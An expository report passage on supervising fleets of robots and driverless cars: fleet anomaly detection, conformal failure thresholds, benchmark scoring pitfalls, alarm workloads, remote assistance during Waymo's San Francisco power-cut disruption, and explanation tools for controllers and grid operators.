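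The track can also cause a bad move. It is plain extruded aluminium with no sensors, and a gap or a piece of food in it can disturb a healthy robot. A data scientist used the robots' data to list suspicious grid locations, and one of them had a broken piece of track that had created a step.

TechInformed doesn't give the calculation, but a simple one could work as follows. Suppose about one move in 1,000 is normally bad. If one robot makes 40 bad moves out of 2,000, spread over 37 squares, the robot is probably faulty. If 30 of 1,500 crossings of one square go wrong, and those 30 involve 29 different robots, the track is the likely cause. This works because each robot crosses many squares and many robots cross each square. The two causes would be harder to separate if one robot spent most of its time near the broken track. The method needs records that identify both the robot and the square,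 because a fleet-wide count of bad moves would barely change in either case.

In a later account from August, Ocado Group (2026) reports that it has more than 17,000 robots across its warehouses and that its cloud software alerts engineers to signs of wear, but it doesn't mention WaveNet. Neither source gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so the broken track is good evidence that the method can work, but we can't tell how often it does.

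### Thresholds for learned robot policies

Some robots run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Engineers have no physical model of how such a network fails, and examples of failure are expensive to collect. Conformal prediction lets them set a threshold using only successful runs.

In the simplest version, engineers record the highest anomaly score in each of, say, 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of these scores. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. More runs allow a lower limit. With only ten, engineers can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11.

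Scores often rise and fall during a task, so a constant threshold can be too loose at the start and too tight later. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the average score at each moment of the successful runs and added a margin. They chose the margin so that a new successful run should have a set probability of staying under the resulting curve from start to finish.

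The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration runs resemble the robot's actual work, which is often untrue in robotics, according to *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026).

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a detector on five tasks. Three were simulated (sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object), and two used real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The detector raised an alarm only when the camera images were unfamiliar and the policy's planned movements were also uncertain. The averages over the five tasks depend heavily on the type of threshold:

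| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Covered by the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | Yes |
| Conformal, varying over the task | 72% | 16% | Yes |
| Simple quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | No |

The researchers had set the limit on false alarms between 1% and 10%, so even the two thresholds covered by the guarantee produced too many. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the guarantee applies only to familiar conditions and the tests included changed ones, such as blocks of different sizes. The researchers also used the same runs for training and calibration, which the proof doesn't strictly allow, and had only ten successful runs for each real task.

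Changed conditions were an even bigger problem for Xu and colleagues. Their best scores had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. But thresholds set under the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, when they crumpled a towel that a robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or swapped a cleaning towel for one of a new colour. Recalibrating helped, but it required successful runs in each new setting. Those runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms they triggered may have been reasonable.

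Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to prepare their detector for such changes by adding runs with clutter and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They measured it by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot arm with one policy, the added runs raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. With a second policy, the detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure.

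*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports a better false alarm rate. On a task with blocks, its detector caught 52% of one policy's failures with no false alarms. But only about 18 successful runs were left for the test after calibration. A detector that raises false alarms on 15% of successful runs would still raise none in 18 runs about one time in 20.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

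An operator choosing a detector has several reasons to distrust scores on published benchmarks, which contain recordings with labelled anomalies. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) cites an argument by Wu and Keogh that many of the anomalies are so obvious that one line of code can find them. Others are mislabelled or impossible to detect, according to *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025).

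The scoring method can be a bigger problem than the data. Many studies use point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose a recording has 10,000 normal readings and one fault that lasts for 1,000 readings, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one reading in the fault, so it gets credit for all 1,000, against about 100 false alarms. Its F1 score is about 0.95, compared with about 0.02 without point adjustment. *PaAno* (2026) says that point adjustment and threshold tuning create an "illusion of effectiveness" for sophisticated methods.

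Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* that ordinary linear regression can match more sophisticated methods of detecting anomalies. Their method predicts each reading from the previous ones and uses the squared prediction error as the anomaly score. On six collections of single-sensor recordings, it had the best average rank among 22 methods, most of them neural networks.

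Their results also depended heavily on the scoring method. On data from a water treatment testbed, the regression had a point-adjusted F1 score of 0.97. When the researchers counted each fault once and required detection within five readings of its start, it scored 0.16. A network called TimesNet dropped from 0.88 to 0.005. The stricter score would be much more useful to an operator who needs to intervene.

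Wu and Keogh criticised several of the collections that Yugay and colleagues used, so the regression's success may partly reflect easy tests. On the archive that Wu and Keogh built as a replacement, the regression scored 0.83, behind a neural network called KAN-AD (0.91) and a method from 2000 that looks for readings in sparsely populated regions of the data (0.88). But the simple methods did well on TSB-AD, a newer and more carefully curated benchmark of over 1,000 recordings, where a variant of the regression ranked first for recordings with several sensors.

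The best detector also depends on the type of fault. Regression was best at sudden spikes and readings that were odd in context. KAN-AD was better when the shape of a whole stretch of readings was wrong, scoring 0.77 against 0.48 on the stricter measure, and it also led on abnormal trends. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes a consensus across surveys of the field that no detector suits every case. A sensible operator would start with regression and replace it only if a more complex method does better on recordings of the fleet's own faults.

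### How many alarms people can handle

A false alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be far too high for a fleet. Suppose software tests 3,000 machines, as many as Ocado had at Erith, once a minute with a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

3,000 × 1,440 minutes × 0.001 = 4,320 false alarms a day

The fleet produces three false alarms a minute. If an operator takes ten minutes to handle each one, the fleet needs 30 operators on duty around the clock just for false alarms.

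The limit of one per ten minutes matches established guidance. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. Both are written for process plants such as refineries, where an operator may know the equipment well, so an alarm about an unfamiliar robot could take longer to handle. The guidance also counts all alarms, so false ones use up time that operators need for real ones.

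Real faults would be hard to find among 4,320 false alarms. If three machines a day develop a fault and the detector catches 90% of the faults, only about one alarm in 1,600 is real. Operators who learn this from experience will probably stop investigating alarms carefully. Cassiadoro and colleagues list accuracy as one of the conditions for control-room staff to trust a new tool.

To keep false alarms within one operator's limit of 144 a day, the rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.003%. Raising the threshold for single readings would achieve this but miss more faults. Combining readings over time is often a better trade-off. The CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5 would produce about 4,600 false alarms a day in this fleet. Doubling the threshold to 10 would cut them to about 30 a day but raise the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10 minutes to 20. The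 extra ten minutes are unimportant for a worn wheel but could be disastrous for an overheating battery. Real errors are seldom independent from one minute to the next, so the true number of false alarms would be higher, and operators should measure it on their own data.

Under the conformal guarantee, a 5% limit on false alarms per run could still allow 15,000 false alarms a day across 3,000 robots that each run 100 tasks a day.

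Many of these flags don't have to be alarms. ISA-18.2 reserves the word for conditions that require a timely response, so a robot that needs a new wheel next week can go on a maintenance list instead. Averages also hide how alarms cluster. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that a major grid disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms just when operators have the least time to read them. They recommend software that traces alarms to a common source and ranks them by priority, which more capable AI may do better.

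### What these methods miss

Comparing machines with their peers fails when the same fault affects all of them. If a software update makes every robot brake late, the median robot also brakes late, so each robot's difference from the median stays near zero. Engineers can compare the fleet with its records from before the update, although the workload may have changed since then. Updating a few hundred machines first is better, because engineers can then compare them with the rest under the same conditions.

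A baseline can also absorb a fault. Many detectors update their baseline as conditions change, for example by moving it a tenth of the way towards each day's reading. If a motor's current drifts upward by 0.2 standard deviations a day, the residual levels off at 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 standard deviations. An alarm set at 3 will probably not trigger on most days, however far the current climbs. A CUSUM chart of the same residuals with k = 0.5 would catch this drift but would usually miss one slower than 0.05 a day, and a drift of 0.05 a day adds up to about 18 standard deviations in a year. A second baseline that never updates would reveal the slower drift. Learned predictors have a similar weakness, because a network trained on recordings from a floor with a permanent bottleneck will predict the bottleneck.

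The most serious gap for overseeing a controller is that these detectors can miss wrong behaviour when it is smooth and confident. Seligmann and colleagues' detector looks for unfamiliar internal signals in the policy and for plans that change erratically from one moment to the next. They acknowledge that it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction. It would, in the same way, be able to miss a driverless taxi that drives steadily past a stopped school bus. Because these detectors measure how unusual behaviour is, they can treat a violation as normal if the controller commits it every time.

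Engineers can check some rules directly, without software that learns what is normal. The missions in the experiment by Salanova and colleagues, for example, were logical formulas such as "visit these places in this order and never enter those zones". Software can test a recorded path against such a formula, and it will flag a violation however often the same violation has happened before. But the test requires data on the facts that the rule depends on. A check for closed lanes can't rely on the car's own perception, so it needs another source, such as the road authority's list of closures.

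## How a machine asks a remote person for help

A detector has to infer from the data that a machine is in trouble, but a driverless car can also report a difficulty itself by requesting remote assistance. The best public descriptions of this process are the seven companies' letters to Senator Markey.

### One request, step by step

A car may come up behind a removal van that blocks its lane, with a few cones around it. If the software can't determine whether to wait or cross the centre line, it sends a request to a remote person. Aurora's driverless trucks do this in situations such as unusual road closures, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Motional's letter describes a car that detects an unusual situation, stops safely, and sends its remote staff the context and a proposed plan.

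Cars send requests for other reasons too. May Mobility's cars need approval for driving choices outside their pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's cars sometimes request more context even when the software could confidently proceed, and some of their requests are only about whether the car is clean. Waymo matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of question, so only some of the staff may be able to take a given request.

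The remote agent sees the street through the car's cameras and other sensors. At Zoox, the agent also sees what the car intends to do. Approving a proposed path is faster than drawing one, but seeing the proposal probably makes the agent less likely to think of alternatives. Waymo and Motional both count speed when they measure their agents' performance, which may add to the temptation to approve.

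In the van example, the agent might approve the plan or suggest another path. Tesla gives its staff the widest powers. They can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 miles an hour.

The car then checks the answer against what its own sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible for hazards the car recognises, such as the cyclist, but the car is poorly equipped to check an answer about the part of the scene it asked for help with because it couldn't interpret it. One Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus because it followed an agent's wrong answer.

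A vehicle's behaviour while it waits depends on the company and the situation. An Aurora truck that gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl before anyone answers. Waymo told the senator that its cars keep making their own decisions and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Two weeks earlier, however, Waymo (2026) had told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car asking for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an agent responds. Both statements can be true, since dark signals are normally a tiny share of requests.

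### Errors that produce no request

Remote assistance works only if the machine's uncertainty is a good guide to danger. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated drones flying around obstacles that a search program had placed to cause trouble. Three people labelled 731 flights as safe or unsafe, and as certain or uncertain. They judged a drone uncertain if its control signals were erratic, for example if it kept turning one way and then the other.

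| | Test set 1 (189 flights) | Test set 2 (542 flights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights that became unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Certain flights that became unsafe | 9 of 157 (6%) | 15 of 376 (4%) |

In the first set, flights that showed significant uncertainty were about 9 times as likely to become unsafe as flights that didn't. In the second set, they were about 19 times as likely, so uncertainty is well worth reporting. But between 11% and 36% of the unsafe flights showed no significant uncertainty. The 36% figure is based on only 25 unsafe flights, and its 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 56%.

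The researchers also trained a neural network to detect erratic changes in the drone's heading. Its first warning came an average of 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle, which would be enough time for a person to answer a request. But the network missed 12 of the 25 unsafe flights in the first set.

These percentages don't carry over to driverless taxis, because the obstacle courses were deliberately hard and erratic steering isn't the same as the internal signals that make a car request help. But a driverless taxi can also be wrong without any sign of doubt, in which case nothing triggers a request.

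Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes, which began months before the November recall, may be an example. Waymo lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It doesn't state in the report whether any of the cars requested help.

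The remedy included better recognition of construction zones and more remote assistance for cars that enter one, but it did not end the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off closure a few days later.

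Another car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that recognising the manoeuvre is a matter of common sense, even for a driver who has never seen one. A remote agent could probably have recognised it from the video, but only if the car had sent a request in time or somebody had been watching.

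### Why people can't simply watch

In February, Waymo had roughly one remote agent on duty for every 17 moving cars. If an agent cycled through 17 video feeds, watching each for two seconds, every car would go unwatched for 32 seconds at a time. At 60 miles an hour, a car would travel more than 850 metres in that time, far enough to enter a closed lane and drive through much of the work zone.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's classic 1948 experiment, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

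Supervising automated vehicles is more varied than watching a pointer, but attention still wanders. In an experiment that the engineer Missy Cummings and her colleagues published in 2013, people supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted for almost half of the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best, apparently by checking back at regular intervals. That strategy works if the vehicles can wait for the next check, but a car heading for a closed lane can't wait that long.

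A request-driven system largely avoids the vigilance problem because every task starts with a prompt, which is a good reason for the companies' design. Fatigue still matters, and the companies handle it differently. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work, and its software checks for inattention. None of the letters gives an error rate for remote staff, so there is no way to tell whether longer shifts lead to more wrong answers.

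### What the companies told Senator Markey

None of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help, but some gave reasons. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it isn't important for judging the system, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. It added that requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes quickly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter.

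Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that the software has improved at getting around obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

Waymo has a point that a raw count of help requests could mislead, since a car that asks freely may be safer than one that seldom does. But it could publish the number of requests that still needed a person, and how long the cars were stopped while waiting. Those figures would be much more useful for judging whether there are enough agents, and would reveal little about how the software works.

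Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* pays more attention to the delay on the connection, for which several companies did give figures:

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 |
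| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and they note that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. They are right to be concerned about Tesla, whose staff can drive a car directly and which gave no figure for its delay. The delay matters much less when staff are advising a stationary car, and even Motional's two delays total only 380 milliseconds.

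The senator also asked how long a person takes to start work on a request. Waymo replied that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the other letters give no figure. An average for normal days can't show what happens when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

### How many cars one agent can help

Researchers at Brigham Young University, including Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, developed a simple estimate in the early 2000s of how many robots one person can manage. They called it fan-out:

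fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a car drives for an hour between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 60 / 0.5 + 1 = 121 cars per agent.

Real limits are lower, because people need time to notice a request and understand an unfamiliar situation. In 2008 Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to a model of one person controlling several drones, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. It fell by 36% when the person handled only exceptions, which is closer to remote assistance.

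One person can manage far more robots by commanding them as a group. In field exercises that Julie Adams and colleagues described in 2023, a single commander deployed a swarm of more than 100 ground and aerial robots. The commander's estimated workload exceeded the overload threshold at times, but only for a few minutes. However, the commander mostly gave orders to groups, while a remote agent at Waymo answers questions about a single car on a particular street.

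The bigger problem for a taxi fleet is that neglect time can drop sharply for many cars at once. A hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars and 70 agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On a normal day, each car needs help once per hour of driving, so the fleet makes about 17 requests a minute and keeps about eight agents busy.

Then something happens across the city, and each car needs help after five minutes of driving. The fan-out drops from 121 to 5 / 0.5 + 1 = 11, so 70 agents can keep up with 770 cars. The other 230 end up in a queue. The wait follows from the rate at which the agents work:

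1. Seventy agents who take 30 seconds per answer clear 140 requests a minute.
2. At that rate, each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer every 1,000 / 140 = 7.1 minutes on average.
3. The car spends five of those minutes driving and half a minute with an agent, so it waits for the remaining 1.6.

If the situation is so confusing that answers take two minutes, the result is much worse:

| | 30-second answers | Two-minute answers |
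| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests cleared per minute | 140 | 35 |
| Average wait for an agent | 1.6 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
| Cars waiting | 230 | 755 |
| Cars with an agent | 70 | 70 |
| Cars driving | 700 | 175 |

Answers take four times as long, but the wait is 13 times as long. Once a queue forms, each extra car on the road lengthens it by one car, so withdrawing cars shortens the queue if they can leave without further help. Zoox wrote that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

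The staffing ratio is about 14 cars per agent on both days, and it looks generous on the first day. If each car's difficulties were unrelated to the others', the number of requests per minute would seldom stray far from 17, and a surge to 140 would be practically impossible. Staffing based on averages depends on that independence, so it fails when one event causes difficulty for many cars, especially if they all run the same software.

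The example leaves out some complications. Cars that solve their own problem shorten the queue, while cars that block each other make it worse.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. These checks had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days after the fire, explains that the company introduced them as a precaution during its early deployment.

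Some traffic signals were out by noon. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable problems in the first few hours, although firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Waymo doesn't explain the timing. The sun set at about the same time, so darkness may have made the intersections harder to interpret, but that is a guess.

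Cars waiting for an answer stood still at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, almost an hour after the surge began.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. That was about a third of the company's fleet of just over 2,500. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. News reports and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right because only 829 were in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

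The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop was at a dark signal, most crossings happened without a long stop. That success rate would have looked respectable on a dashboard, but the cars still blocked streets because the failures came at the same time and in the same part of the city.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, once for 41 minutes. A stopped Waymo also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency believes the incident counts are too low because its staff were too busy to report everything.

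Emergency dispatchers then had to wait in a second queue. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Ending new rides doesn't remove cars from the street, and those heading to a depot may still have had to cross dark signals. The order in which agents answered requests could also have mattered. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. An agent who handles each request separately may answer one from a car that has no room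 to move.

The mobile network may also have contributed to the delays. LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who said shortly after the outage that its effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In its January account to the regulator, Waymo attributed the slow responses to the volume of requests and didn't mention connectivity. Hiring more agents could help with the volume of requests, but it wouldn't help cars that can't connect to an agent.

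Waymo has since made several changes. Its staff can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Both are sensible, and the alert is a good use of aggregate telemetry because a count of requests by type and district can reveal a shared problem that no agent would recognise from one car. However, sending fewer requests gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake at an intersection.

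City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. Its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people they had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). They also declined to say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic. Since July, a state law has required companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. The law doesn't cover requests that come from the cars.

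Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. The hour between the surge and the suspension supports his view. But the software was designed to make cars wait for confirmation, and Waymo's main remedy was to change that, so the problem wasn't clearly one of management alone.

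Cummings, who once advised the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Both experts want extra permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size. The queue example supports this, because a small fleet with the same ratio of cars to agents would leave far fewer cars in the road.

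Koopman also wants regulators to require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Waymo's new alert counts requests about dark signals, but an earthquake would also cause requests about rubble, damaged roads and crowds. The earthquake could bring down the mobile network too, and then the cars would have to get off the road without advice.

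## Explaining a controller's decisions to its overseers

A car may stop in the road by mistake or for a good reason that nobody else can see. To tell which, an overseer needs to know why the controller stopped the car instead of doing something else. An engineer deciding whether to keep a software version in service also needs to know what the controller will do in situations that haven't come up yet.

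### Why this action and not another

Engineers can look for the cause of a decision by replaying it. They feed the recorded inputs into the same version of the software, check that it repeats the original action, and then change one input at a time. For example, if a robot stopped near a worker, but the simulated robot drives on when they delete the worker from the input, the worker's presence caused the stop. Replay requires the old software, any random numbers it used, and the complete inputs, which take up a lot of storage.

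A robot can also log its reasons as it acts. In one of Temel's simulated cases, a warehouse robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away, estimated the collision risk at 0.70 and stopped. It also logged that it would have slowed down if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes the changes that would have led to a different action. It is useful because an engineer can test it, for instance by replaying the scene with the worker 2.1 metres away.

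Temel's measure of quality doesn't test whether a logged rationale is true. It counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale. The score is also unclear, because Temel gives it as 98.1% but reports that 23 of the 500 records fell short, which would make it 95.4%.

A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" If the controller plans with explicit goals and constraints, software can add the overseer's alternative as a requirement and plan again. Sometimes no plan satisfies that requirement. *Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (2020) gives an example in which a robot has to charge at least twice. With fewer charges, its battery would run out at step 8 on its current route, and any other route would miss a required stop.

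In other cases the alternative is just as good. *Flexible and Explainable Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (2021) describes two robots that must pass through the same cell of a small warehouse. An engineer asks why Robot 2 waits. The software replies that it doesn't have to, and presents another four-step plan in which Robot 1 waits instead. The reply is correct, but an engineer who looked only at Robot 2 would wrongly conclude that neither robot had to wait.

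### What the controller will do elsewhere

Nobody can watch everything a controller does, so researchers have looked for ways to choose a few revealing moments. In 2018 Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, a method that makes a short video of the moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores each situation s by

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the controller expects if it takes action a. Suppose a car expects 10 from braking for a pedestrian and −90 from driving on. The score is 100. On an empty road, where it expects 10 from holding its speed and 8 from slowing down, the score is 2, so the video shows the pedestrian. Amir and Amir tested the method on software agents that played Ms. Pac-Man with different levels of skill, and it helped people judge which agents were better.

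The scores come from the controller's own estimates, so the method has the same weakness as keeping full records only of flagged decisions. If a car confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the moment scores low and the video leaves it out. Adding some random moments would help too. Also, many learned controllers copy recorded behaviour and never calculate Q, so engineers would need another way to score their decisions.

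### Two robots and one corridor

A robot's behaviour is harder to explain in a fleet because other robots often cause it, sometimes only collectively. Suppose a controller diverts robots from an aisle whenever the aisle contains more than 20, and it now contains 25. An engineer replays the decision 25 times, removing a different robot each time. The controller still orders the detour every time because 24 robots are too many, so the test finds no cause. The count and the limit explain the detour, so here an aggregate is more useful than any individual record.

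Overseers may also want to confirm that a plan has no collisions. *MAPS-X* (2020) explains a plan for several robots as a short series of pictures, each covering one period of the plan. The robots' paths within a picture must not touch, and a person can check this at a glance. If the paths don't touch, the robots can't collide during that period, whatever their speeds.

Take two robots that start in separate bays, go through the same corridor in the same direction, and end in separate bays. The corridor has nine cells, so each trip takes ten moves. If Robot B sets off two moves after Robot A, it is always two cells behind in the corridor. One picture can then cover only a single move for most of the trip, because after two moves B is standing where A was at the start of the picture. A longer delay makes the plan slower but easier to check:

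| B's delay (moves) | Moves until both arrive | Pictures needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |

In the last plan, A goes through while B stands still, and then B goes through. *MAPS-X* includes a similar trade-off, in which one robot waits until another is far ahead before entering a corridor. Warehouse operators would rarely accept a plan that takes two-thirds longer just to make it easier to read.

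The method also becomes difficult on a large floor. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022) note in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* that finding paths with a short enough explanation is NP-hard in both the size of the map and the number of robots, so no known method is fast in every case. Even if the software found such a plan for several hundred robots, each picture would contain several hundred lines, so software should check for collisions. People could use the pictures to investigate one junction.

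### Letting grid operators choose

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, takes a different approach with a tool called GridOptions. When a line is likely to overload, operators can sometimes relieve it at little cost by changing the connections inside a substation to redirect power onto other lines, but there are far too many combinations for a person to try.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the first version searched for daily plans on a part of the grid with nine controllable substations:

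1. It calculates the flows for every permitted configuration, using the forecast for the next day and a fast approximation.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within the limits for many hours.
3. It combines them into plans for the whole day, using many different weightings of goals such as low line loading and few switching actions.
4. It groups similar plans and picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
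5. It checks these with the more accurate simulator that operators already use.

Operators see a table with the highest line loading for each hour, both in normal operation and after the failure of any one component, and the number of substations to change. The table also includes the default plan. Operators can compare the consequences to see why another plan wasn't chosen, without having to trust a written reason.

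In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each completed 11 small tasks in the control room. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two asked about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. The operators' trust in AI tools averaged 69.

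Three of the operators also did longer tasks and rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and its workload at 0. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done so well in the first part, so these ratings probably overstate how good the tool is. A workload of 0 also suggests that the tasks were too easy to reveal much.

The bigger gap is that the trial included no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that operators can find their way around the tool, but not whether they would notice a bad plan. The recordings give one small reason for concern. Operators sometimes skipped the final step of opening the drawing that shows exactly which switches to change, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time if the plan is what they expect, but the drawing is also where they would notice a wrong switch.

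A list of options can also leave out the best one, and an operator who sees only the list can't tell. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) used TenneT data to compare an evolutionary search with an exact method that finds every best trade-off within set limits. The exact method took under three minutes for a very congested day, once the flow calculations were done. It found plans with little switching and no overloads that the evolutionary search missed. The researchers didn't test GridOptions, but it also relies on sampling and shortcuts, so it could miss good plans too.

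Operators can object to a plan for reasons that the software doesn't include. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed configurations to European grid operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into constraints, such as safe voltage angles and coordination with neighbouring grids. Having operators explain their decisions to developers seems at least as useful as having the software explain its plans to operators, because each rejected plan can improve the next list of plans.

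The trial results may not apply under time pressure. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators think aloud in two control-room sessions. When operators plan a day ahead, forecasts are uncertain but they have time to explore. In real time, they know what the problem is but have to act fast, and 25 plans are too many. The researchers propose letting operators restrict the search to one region and get an answer within five minutes. They have designed this interaction but haven't yet tested whether it improves decisions.

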